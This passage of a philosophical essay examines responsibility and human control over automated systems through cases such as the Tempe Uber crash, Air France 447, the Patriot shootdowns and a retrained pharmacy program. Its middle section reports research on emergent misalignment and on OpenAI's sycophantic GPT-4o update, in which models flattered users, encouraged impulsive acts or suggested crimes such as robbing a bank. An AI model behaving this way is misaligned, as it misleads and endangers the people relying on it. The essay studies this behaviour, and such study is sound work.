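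They also sketch a design rule under which a system follows a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver tries to drive past a wrecked car, but his own car takes control and pulls over because he has a legal duty to help. They don't insist on this rule, and they note that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company, a society or a state can have meaningful human control over a system. But John's car can follow a law that legislators passed thirty years ago. If they repealed it tomorrow, the car would keep stopping at accidents until somebody changed its software. The car tracks the legislature's reason through a rule in its software, and the legislators are part of the mechanism's history. The scale is therefore a good guide to whose reasons a system serves, but it doesn't show which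 parts make up the mechanism.

A system can make individual decisions well and still produce a bad overall pattern. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour and declines some meeting requests, each for a good local reason, such as a slot that is already full. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

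If she approved every message herself, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down her purposes, limits and values beforehand, and when the agent must consult her. She then inspects its work and revises her instructions. They add that the revisions must take effect quickly enough to keep pace with her inspections. If the agent produces the next batch of refusals before her changes reach it, she will be documenting the failure without correcting it.

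Under the time limit, the same person can be outside the mechanism for a single action and inside it for a long series of actions. When the agent turns away one student on Tuesday morning, the woman is part of the history of that refusal. If she reviews the agent's work every evening and her changes take effect by the next day, she is also part of the mechanism behind the pattern of its decisions over a whole term.

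### Many hands

So far, we could trace the drowning to somebody who ignored a warning. Suppose instead that nobody did. A test engineer saw a bus drive through a large puddle and reported it. Her manager gave the report a low priority because the city had promised to close flooded roads. The official who closes the roads left the underpass open because he understood that the buses could detect water. Each had good reason to rely on the others.

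The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in 1980, when writing about government officials. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. Sometimes this is because we don't know who did what. In the bus example we know what everyone did, but no one person had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility for the death requires. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a related effect in AI systems with many users, where responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody feels morally engaged.

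Baum and colleagues hold that the maker and the user of an AI agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm, since they don't treat responsibility as a fixed quantity that people must divide. People who are answerable owe those affected an explanation because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if they weren't at fault. Because answerability depends on this history, the maker can be answerable without being part of the mechanism. Answerability also requires less than guidance control does. But Baum and colleagues only consider one person overseeing one or more agents, and leave aside shared oversight and oversight by institutions.

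Christian List and Philip Pettit give a different kind of answer in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. Its judgements can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose the maker's policy is to withdraw the buses if the fault is real and could hurt someone, and its three directors vote as follows.

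| | Is the fault real? | Could such a fault hurt someone? | Withdraw the buses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict the company's policy. The board could be consistent by letting the first two votes settle the third question, but it would then withdraw the buses even though two of the three directors wanted to keep them. List and Pettit think such a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and gather evidence about its options, and has the control needed to choose between them.

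A company like this could plausibly own its process for correcting faults, even though the engineer and the manager may each have too small a role to own it. The company can keep records of what its buses do, accept that it is a fair target for complaints about them, and do both on the basis of evidence, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza require of a person.

But the organisational boundary usually includes more than one company. In the bus example it includes the maker, the bus company and the city, which have no shared way of forming judgements and so are not one agent by List and Pettit's standard. Boeing and the regulator that certified its aircraft were also separate organisations. Group agency can give each organisation ownership of its own part, but the passenger drowned because of a misunderstanding between the maker and the city, and neither owned the whole arrangement.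 They could create an owner by setting up a joint safety board with its own engineers and the power to stop the buses. The board could take responsibility for how the buses and the road closures worked together, but only from the day it started work.

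## Is a retrained or continually learning system still the same mechanism?

A safety board that accepts responsibility for a fleet of minibuses on Monday may be responsible for different software on Tuesday. Makers can update a system while people are using it, and some systems change as they learn from new cases. After either kind of change, we have to decide whether the mechanism is still the same.

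Suppose a pharmacist has used a program for two years to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. She no longer weighs most combinations herself, so by the rule we used for AI advice, the program is part of what decides. She knows that it is good with herbal remedies but poor with doses for small children, so she works those out by hand. Then the maker retrains the program on new prescriptions without telling her. The next day, a man comes to collect ciclosporin, which stops his body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. His record shows that he also takes St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens the drug. The old version would have warned her, but the new one doesn't, so she hands over the medicine and he loses the kidney.

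The test of responsiveness holds fixed the mechanism that actually operated, which here includes the version of the program that ran on Tuesday. The program's earlier warnings about herbal remedies are evidence about that version only if the update left the mechanism the same.

Whether the mechanism is the same also matters for ownership. Ownership has to rest on evidence, and the pharmacist's evidence comes from two years with the old version. If the new version is a different kind of mechanism, she acted on Tuesday from one she had never made her own.

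### Four criteria

We could say that the program stays the same as long as it keeps the same *weights*, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. We could instead judge whether it is the same by its *architecture* (the design of the network that holds the weights) together with its purpose, by its pattern of responses to reasons, or by the process through which it learns.

| What has to stay the same | Same mechanism on Tuesday? | What follows for the pharmacist |
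|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Her two years of experience no longer support ownership |
| Architecture and purpose | Yes | She still owns the mechanism, including its mistake about St John's wort |
| Pattern of responses to reasons | Not for herbal remedies, but perhaps for other combinations | She owns it only where it still works as she expects |
| Learning process | Yes, if the maker trained it as before | She owns it if she took responsibility for a program that learns |

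The weights criterion resembles the proposal to identify a person's mechanism with her exact brain state, but it works better in the test of responsiveness. A person's brain changes whenever she learns of a new reason. Most programs keep the same weights whatever prescription we enter, so we can vary the reasons freely. (A program that learned from every prescription would lose this advantage.)

However, the criterion is too strict for ownership. If the maker retrained the program only to correct the spelling of one drug, the pharmacist would have to start again. The weights also don't fully determine how a system behaves, because makers can change its standing instructions. To test Tuesday's mechanism, we should hold both the weights and the instructions fixed.

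### How much a small update can change

A system can keep its architecture and purpose, which are easier to check, and still behave very differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

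OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured flattery. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

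This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no figure for how much the behaviour changed. Experiments on *emergent misalignment* provide better evidence. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 requests and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, then gave each resulting model 44 prompts that might reveal malicious or unethical behaviour. Training on wrong answers in any subject made the model misbehave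 broadly, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of correct and wrong answers, some misalignment appeared with 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. They then took the model that had learned insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level. A retrained model that passes the old test again may therefore still differ from the original model. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did, brings back the old weights.

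Later studies found the effect in other models, though its size varies greatly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that four models gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time after harmful fine-tuning, and rarely after harmless fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. The most affected model had also become less capable, which may explain part of its score. The fine-tuning method may have altered too little of the least affected model to change its behaviour much.

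Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they don't show that an ordinary update is likely to do this much damage. But they do show that the architecture-and-purpose criterion is too lenient, because by that criterion the pharmacist would still own her program even if the update had made it approve every lethal dose.

### Was the new behaviour there already?

An update might also bring out a tendency that the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the bad behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found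 that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

We could conclude that fine-tuning strengthens one part of an existing mechanism, or that it makes a different mechanism the deciding one. The same facts fit both descriptions, as they do in the case of Brown and his surge of energy. Even if the tendency was there before fine-tuning, an operator who had never seen it had no evidence on which to take responsibility for it. Discovering that it was already there matters more for makers, because a maker who can predict a change has less excuse for releasing it.

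### Responses and learning

The pharmacist relies on the program to respond to certain reasons, so its pattern of responses seems the best guide to ownership. But the pattern is a poor guide to which mechanism we should test for responsiveness, because we have to identify a mechanism before we can find out how it responds. Also, if the pattern defined the mechanism, no mechanism could become better or worse at responding to reasons.

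Showing that a pattern has stayed the same is also hard. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models in which both models scored the same on eight questions that researchers often use to measure emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of activity linked to toxic characters became stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score on their test was still zero. A maker who reruns a short test after an update and gets the same result has therefore learned little about what operators can rely on.

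The learning-process criterion avoids the problem of a mechanism that can't improve, but it is hard to say when a learning process stays the same. OpenAI added users' ratings to the signals it already used to train GPT-4o. The process stayed the same if we describe it as "training on several signals" but changed if we describe it as "training on these signals", which is the generality problem again. Even an unchanged process can produce a bad version, as happened in the pharmacist's case.

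It seems best to judge responsiveness and ownership by different criteria. For responsiveness, we should test the exact version that ran, with its weights and instructions. For ownership, we should ask whether that version still responds in the ways the operator had good reason to rely on. Fischer and Ravizza use one criterion, the kind of mechanism, for both. This works fairly well for people, because ordinary practical reasoning produces their actions and they have learned to regard it as their own.

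On this view, Tuesday's mechanism could not respond to the reason that mattered, and the pharmacist did not own that failure. She still owns her use of the program for combinations it handles as before, and her own calculations of children's doses. Responsibility for the lost kidney may trace back to the maker's decision to release the update without telling her. It may also trace back to her, if she never checked what had changed despite knowing that the maker often changed the program.

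### Why people can change and keep ownership

Suppose the pharmacist reads that a new antibiotic is dangerous when taken with a common heart drug, and stops approving the combination. She doesn't have to take responsibility for her judgement again, because the beliefs by which she first did so concern her practical reasoning in general and still apply after she learns a new fact.

She also knows that she has changed her mind, and why. If she later decides that the article was wrong, she can change it back. People don't always notice how they change. She might slowly become impatient with elderly customers, and we would still blame her for being rude to them. So ownership can't require her to notice and endorse every change. But she could notice her impatience if she paid attention or listened to a colleague, whereas nothing on her screen on Tuesday showed that the program had changed.

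Operators often depend on the maker to tell them when a system has changed. OpenAI admits that it did not actively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and that its release notes had too little detail. What people learn also tends to stay closer to its subject than what a model learns. A mechanic who picks up bad habits at work doesn't usually start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that we can anticipate such effects in models by asking what sort of person would be good at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere. This may help a maker foresee trouble, but the pharmacist can't ask the question unless she knows what the training task was.

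Fischer's view of manipulation supports the idea that sudden changes from outside can undermine ownership. As *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* explains, he thinks a person can be responsible even if someone planned his whole life at the start, but not if someone manipulates him directly at the time of action, because the mechanism is then not his own. A model's original training is somewhat like the plan at the start, and an overnight update is more like the manipulation.

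The comparison is imperfect because the maker hasn't altered the pharmacist's brain, and she may have agreed to automatic updates. If the maker tells her what changed and she can try the new version before relying on it, she has a good claim to own that version. Her claim is much weaker if she only ticked a box accepting automatic updates two years earlier.

### How regulators treat changes

Regulators also have to decide whether a changed system is still the one they assessed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December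 2024.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.)

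Neither regulator requires the weights to stay the same. Both consider the system's purpose and performance, along with whether the maker planned the change, which is not part of any of our four criteria. Considering the plan makes sense when deciding whether a maker needs new approval, because the regulator can examine it in advance. But a change can be part of an approved plan and still surprise the operator. If the pharmacist's program were a medical device, a plan could permit regular retraining and require tests of its overall accuracy but not of its warnings about herbal remedies. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to explain how they will inform users about updates, which partly protects ownership.

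### Weapons that learn

The same problem is more serious for weapons that adjust themselves in response to what they encounter. Their behaviour is harder to predict, so some critics conclude that people can't have meaningful control over them. Miller (2025) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that control comes in degrees, and that unpredictability reduces it but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. We therefore have to ask whether the loss of control is morally acceptable in the circumstances.

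Miller thinks using an autonomous weapon may be acceptable if it cannot learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates where there are no civilians. He also considers what is at stake, such as a country's survival. He would prohibit autonomous weapons that humans cannot override once activated. If a weapon causes unjust harm, he holds the commanders who used it responsible if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable.

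Preventing a weapon from learning during a mission is the most useful of these conditions for guidance control. The weights stay fixed from launch to return, so engineers can test the version that will fly. But the weapon may still change between missions, just as the pharmacist's program changed overnight. The models in the experiments on emergent misalignment had also finished learning before anyone questioned them. So after each update, the crew would need new tests and a clear account of the changes before the next mission.

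Miller's other conditions mostly limit the harm a weapon can do. A smaller warhead, for example, doesn't help it tell a farmer from a soldier. The absence of civilians is more complicated. Todd and Tognazzini's repair concerns the reason actually present, so a weapon that can't recognise civilians doesn't fail the test on a mission where there are none. But if a family returns to the area unexpectedly, the weapon will miss the reason to hold fire, and the crew's power to override it will help only if someone sees the family in time. Miller gives good grounds for thinking that using a learning weapon can sometimes be justified, but in many of those cases people would have less control than before, and the justification would be that they can accept this.

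## What happens when the boundary is drawn around the nearest operator?

If a weapon's crew had the power to override it and didn't, people will probably blame the crew, even if nobody could have seen the victims in time. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a *moral crumple zone* as a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

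### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe had accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes couldn't supply water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

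Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But a pipe had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

We can restate her point in terms of guidance control. Fischer tells us to hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated. If we draw the boundary around the operators, that mechanism is their reasoning from a misleading tank reading. Their reasoning responded to what the tank showed and could not respond to the loss of water. They would have left the pumps on if they had known that the water was low, but they would then have been reasoning from different information, so this doesn't show that their actual reasoning could respond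 to the loss.

Drawing the boundary around the operator doesn't have to lead to this mistake. The nurse with the automated pump also passed the test when the boundary was drawn around her, and we could still excuse her. Operators become crumple zones when people establish that a rested, informed operator in full charge would have coped, but never ask whether the actual operator was rested, informed or in full charge.

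The pilots of Air France flight 447 had better information but little relevant practice. In 2009, their Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against stalls. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and a recorded voice announced a stall. He kept pulling, although the remedy for a stall is to lower the nose.

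When the wings met the air at 41 degrees, about four times the angle at which a stall begins, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it looked wrong because the reading became valid and the warning returned whenever a pilot did it. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

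A calm pilot with plenty of practice would have lowered the nose. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus computers, and they had to take over just when the computers could no longer handle the situation. According to Elish, certification adds to the problem because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure. Still, the first warnings were correct, and she accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, which makes them a less clear example than the operators at Three Mile Island.

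American headlines about the 2009 Rio-Paris crash concentrated on the pilots, as some early commentary on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later did. The headlines left out Airbus and Air France, but French courts examined the companies' role. In 2023, a court acquitted both because it found imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026, an appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). As a judgement about control, "solely" seems too strong because it leaves out the pilots' failure to lower the nose.

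### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

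| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
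| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

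Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

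The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the collision, Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two.

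Cameras filmed Uber's operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's training prepared operators for people crossing in the middle of the road, so the company knew about the danger that its software could not predict.

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

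### Tempe under the three boundaries

Under the operator boundary, we should test the way Vasquez actually supervised, which was to look at the road between glances at her phone. An attentive supervisor would probably have braked, but Vasquez could not respond to anything on the road for about five seconds. She therefore lacked guidance control during that time, as Dan did when he ran over the pedestrian, and her responsibility traces back to her decision to play the show. She would presumably have put the phone away if a manager had been sitting beside her, and she had learned in training that the software had limits.

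However, the NTSB calls one 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip a clear example of deliberate distraction, but calls Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a system poorly, usually because it seldom fails. (Automation bias, which affected the radiologists, is a related problem.) Both descriptions may be true, but they affect tracing differently. Vasquez could control whether she started a television show, but people have much less control over whether their minds wander after months of watching a car drive itself. If she had only been daydreaming, responsibility would have been easier to trace to Uber's decision to leave one person alone with this task than to any choice of hers.

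Under the operator-machine boundary, we hold fixed the software and Vasquez's divided attention. Together, Vasquez and the software would have stopped for a red light or a slow car ahead, so they satisfy weak reactivity. But they could not respond to a woman crossing the road with a bicycle while Vasquez was looking down, so they fail under Todd and Tognazzini's repair.

The time limit we used for the minibus also applies when the boundary is drawn around the organisation. Nobody in Uber's offices could have responded within 5.6 seconds, so the company is part of the collision's history, not its deciding mechanism. But its managers had months to respond to evidence that operators were using phones, and they were part of the mechanism that kept cars with one operator on the road. They could recognise phone use as a reason to act, since they retrained or dismissed the operators they caught,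 but they didn't act on the reason it gave them to check everyone else. It is harder to say who owned this mechanism, because the test division had no dedicated safety manager and left safety duties to its head of operations.

| Boundary | What we test | Result | Where responsibility leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, imagined as attentive | Supervision that did not take place | Passes | Vasquez alone |
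| Operator | Her actual supervision | Fails in the last seconds | Her decision to play the show |
| Operator-machine | Her supervision and the software | Fails under the repair | Her decision, and Uber's choices about the software and the braking |
| Organisational | Uber's running of the tests over several months | Passes | The company and its managers |

The first row describes the moral crumple zone. Its boundary is almost the same as the second row's, but it replaces the mechanism that actually operated with a better one.

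### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that many people would choose something like the first row. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Counterparts when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less.

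This might be reasonable if the human's whole job was to catch the machine's mistakes. But Niek Beckers and colleagues found in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes that They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022) that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. So telling people that an operator had limited control may not stop them from blaming the operator.

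However, people aren't always lenient towards machines. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du compared crashes caused only by the automation with equivalent crashes caused only by the human. About a thousand participants across four experiments judged the automation and its makers more harshly. Drivers therefore seem to be judged more harshly than the automation mainly when both are at fault, which is also when the choice of boundary matters most. All these participants judged short, invented stories, whereas a jury may hear weeks of evidence about a company.

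In the Benavides case, a federal jury in Miami held both the driver and the carmaker responsible for a crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict.

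The jury treated McGee's carelessness as only part of the explanation. Guidance control can't produce percentages like these, but it can separate what each party controlled. McGee controlled his decision to reach for the phone, and Tesla controlled how it designed Autopilot and what it told drivers about the system.

### Whether drivers can tell

One way to settle such cases might be to ask operators how much control they felt they had. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator. The automated steering sometimes headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together, and in the other, the automation gave way when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough.

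The researchers expected that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, but found the opposite. Complacency doesn't fully explain this, because in the shared mode drivers reacted faster and also reported more control. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. Some drivers also said they felt less responsible when they were physically disengaged from the steering, or when the automation seemed to force them into a movement.

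George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the study had so few participants, all aged between 23 and 36 and recruited around one Dutch university. The results are still a reason not to rely on an operator's own impression of control. A driver who reacts dangerously late may sincerely say that she was in control, and an operator who says she felt like a passenger may still have had time to act.

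### At fault, or a crumple zone?

A wide boundary can leave nobody answerable for a death. If every accident leads back to a company's safety culture, an operator who watches television at work can say that her managers should have stopped her, and the managers can reply that she knew the rules. Operators who expect to escape blame may also take less care. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

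This danger is a good reason to consider the operator's choices, but not to consider them alone. Vasquez can answer fully for playing the show while Uber's managers answer fully for leaving her alone and unwatched, as with the makers and users of AI agents that Baum and colleagues discuss. A narrow boundary can also keep others from having to answer for their part, as in Tempe, where only the person in the driver's seat was criminally charged.

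To find out whether an operator was a crumple zone, we could start by asking how other operators would have done with the same training, displays and hours of uneventful watching. A fresh volunteer who expects an emergency would be the imaginary operator again. If most operators would have failed too, the failure probably tells us more about the job than about the person. We would also need to know whether the operator could reasonably have avoided the danger earlier, and whether anyone else knew of it and had the power to reduce it. If investigators or courts paid far less attention to those other people's choices, the operator was probably carrying some of their blame.

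The timing of the blame is another clue. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. In Tempe, the police chief gave his view of Uber long before the NTSB finished its investigation.

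The operators at Three Mile Island look like a crumple zone by these standards, since anyone reading the same instruments might have made the same mistake. Vasquez is harder to classify. The 18 other operators show she was not the only one to use a phone, but Uber checked too rarely for us to know how common it was. She could easily have left hers in her bag, so she was at fault. She was also a crumple zone, because she alone faced criminal charges after a crash that depended partly on Uber's decisions to disable the Volvo's braking, remove the second operator and leave the recordings unwatched.

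## Where did control lie in the Patriot shootdowns and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes?

Unlike Vasquez, who was looking down when she should have been watching the road, the operators in two other well-documented cases were paying attention and trying to save lives. In 2003, American soldiers operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. In 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and 346 people died when they crashed.

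### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator as they descended towards their base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Patriot's software identified such missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered many types from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado met them once it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much more specific to the known threat from Iraq.

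*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) should have exposed the mistake. A ground unit sends a signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted signal, Mode 4, but got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

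The battery may have had trouble getting those codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought such a picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and they did. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), though he may be counting from a later moment. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained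 Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the Patriot battery was in a semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to approve each launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". Both descriptions can be correct, because the procedure may require a person to press the button but leave her little else to do.

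### A Navy jet near Karbala

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any more missiles were fired. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired at once, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. One possible explanation, according to Scharre, is that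 the missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where its target should have been, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the jet.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. Its summary, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), said that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

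The two accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. If Central Command is right, several people considered the evidence and made the same mistake. If Hawley is right, the director had guidance control of an order to get ready, and the software turned that order into a launch. The launch would not have happened without the order, so Fischer and Ravizza's two-stage account can still connect the director to White's death. The director's responsibility would then depend on whether someone in that position could reasonably be expected to know which mode the batteries were in.

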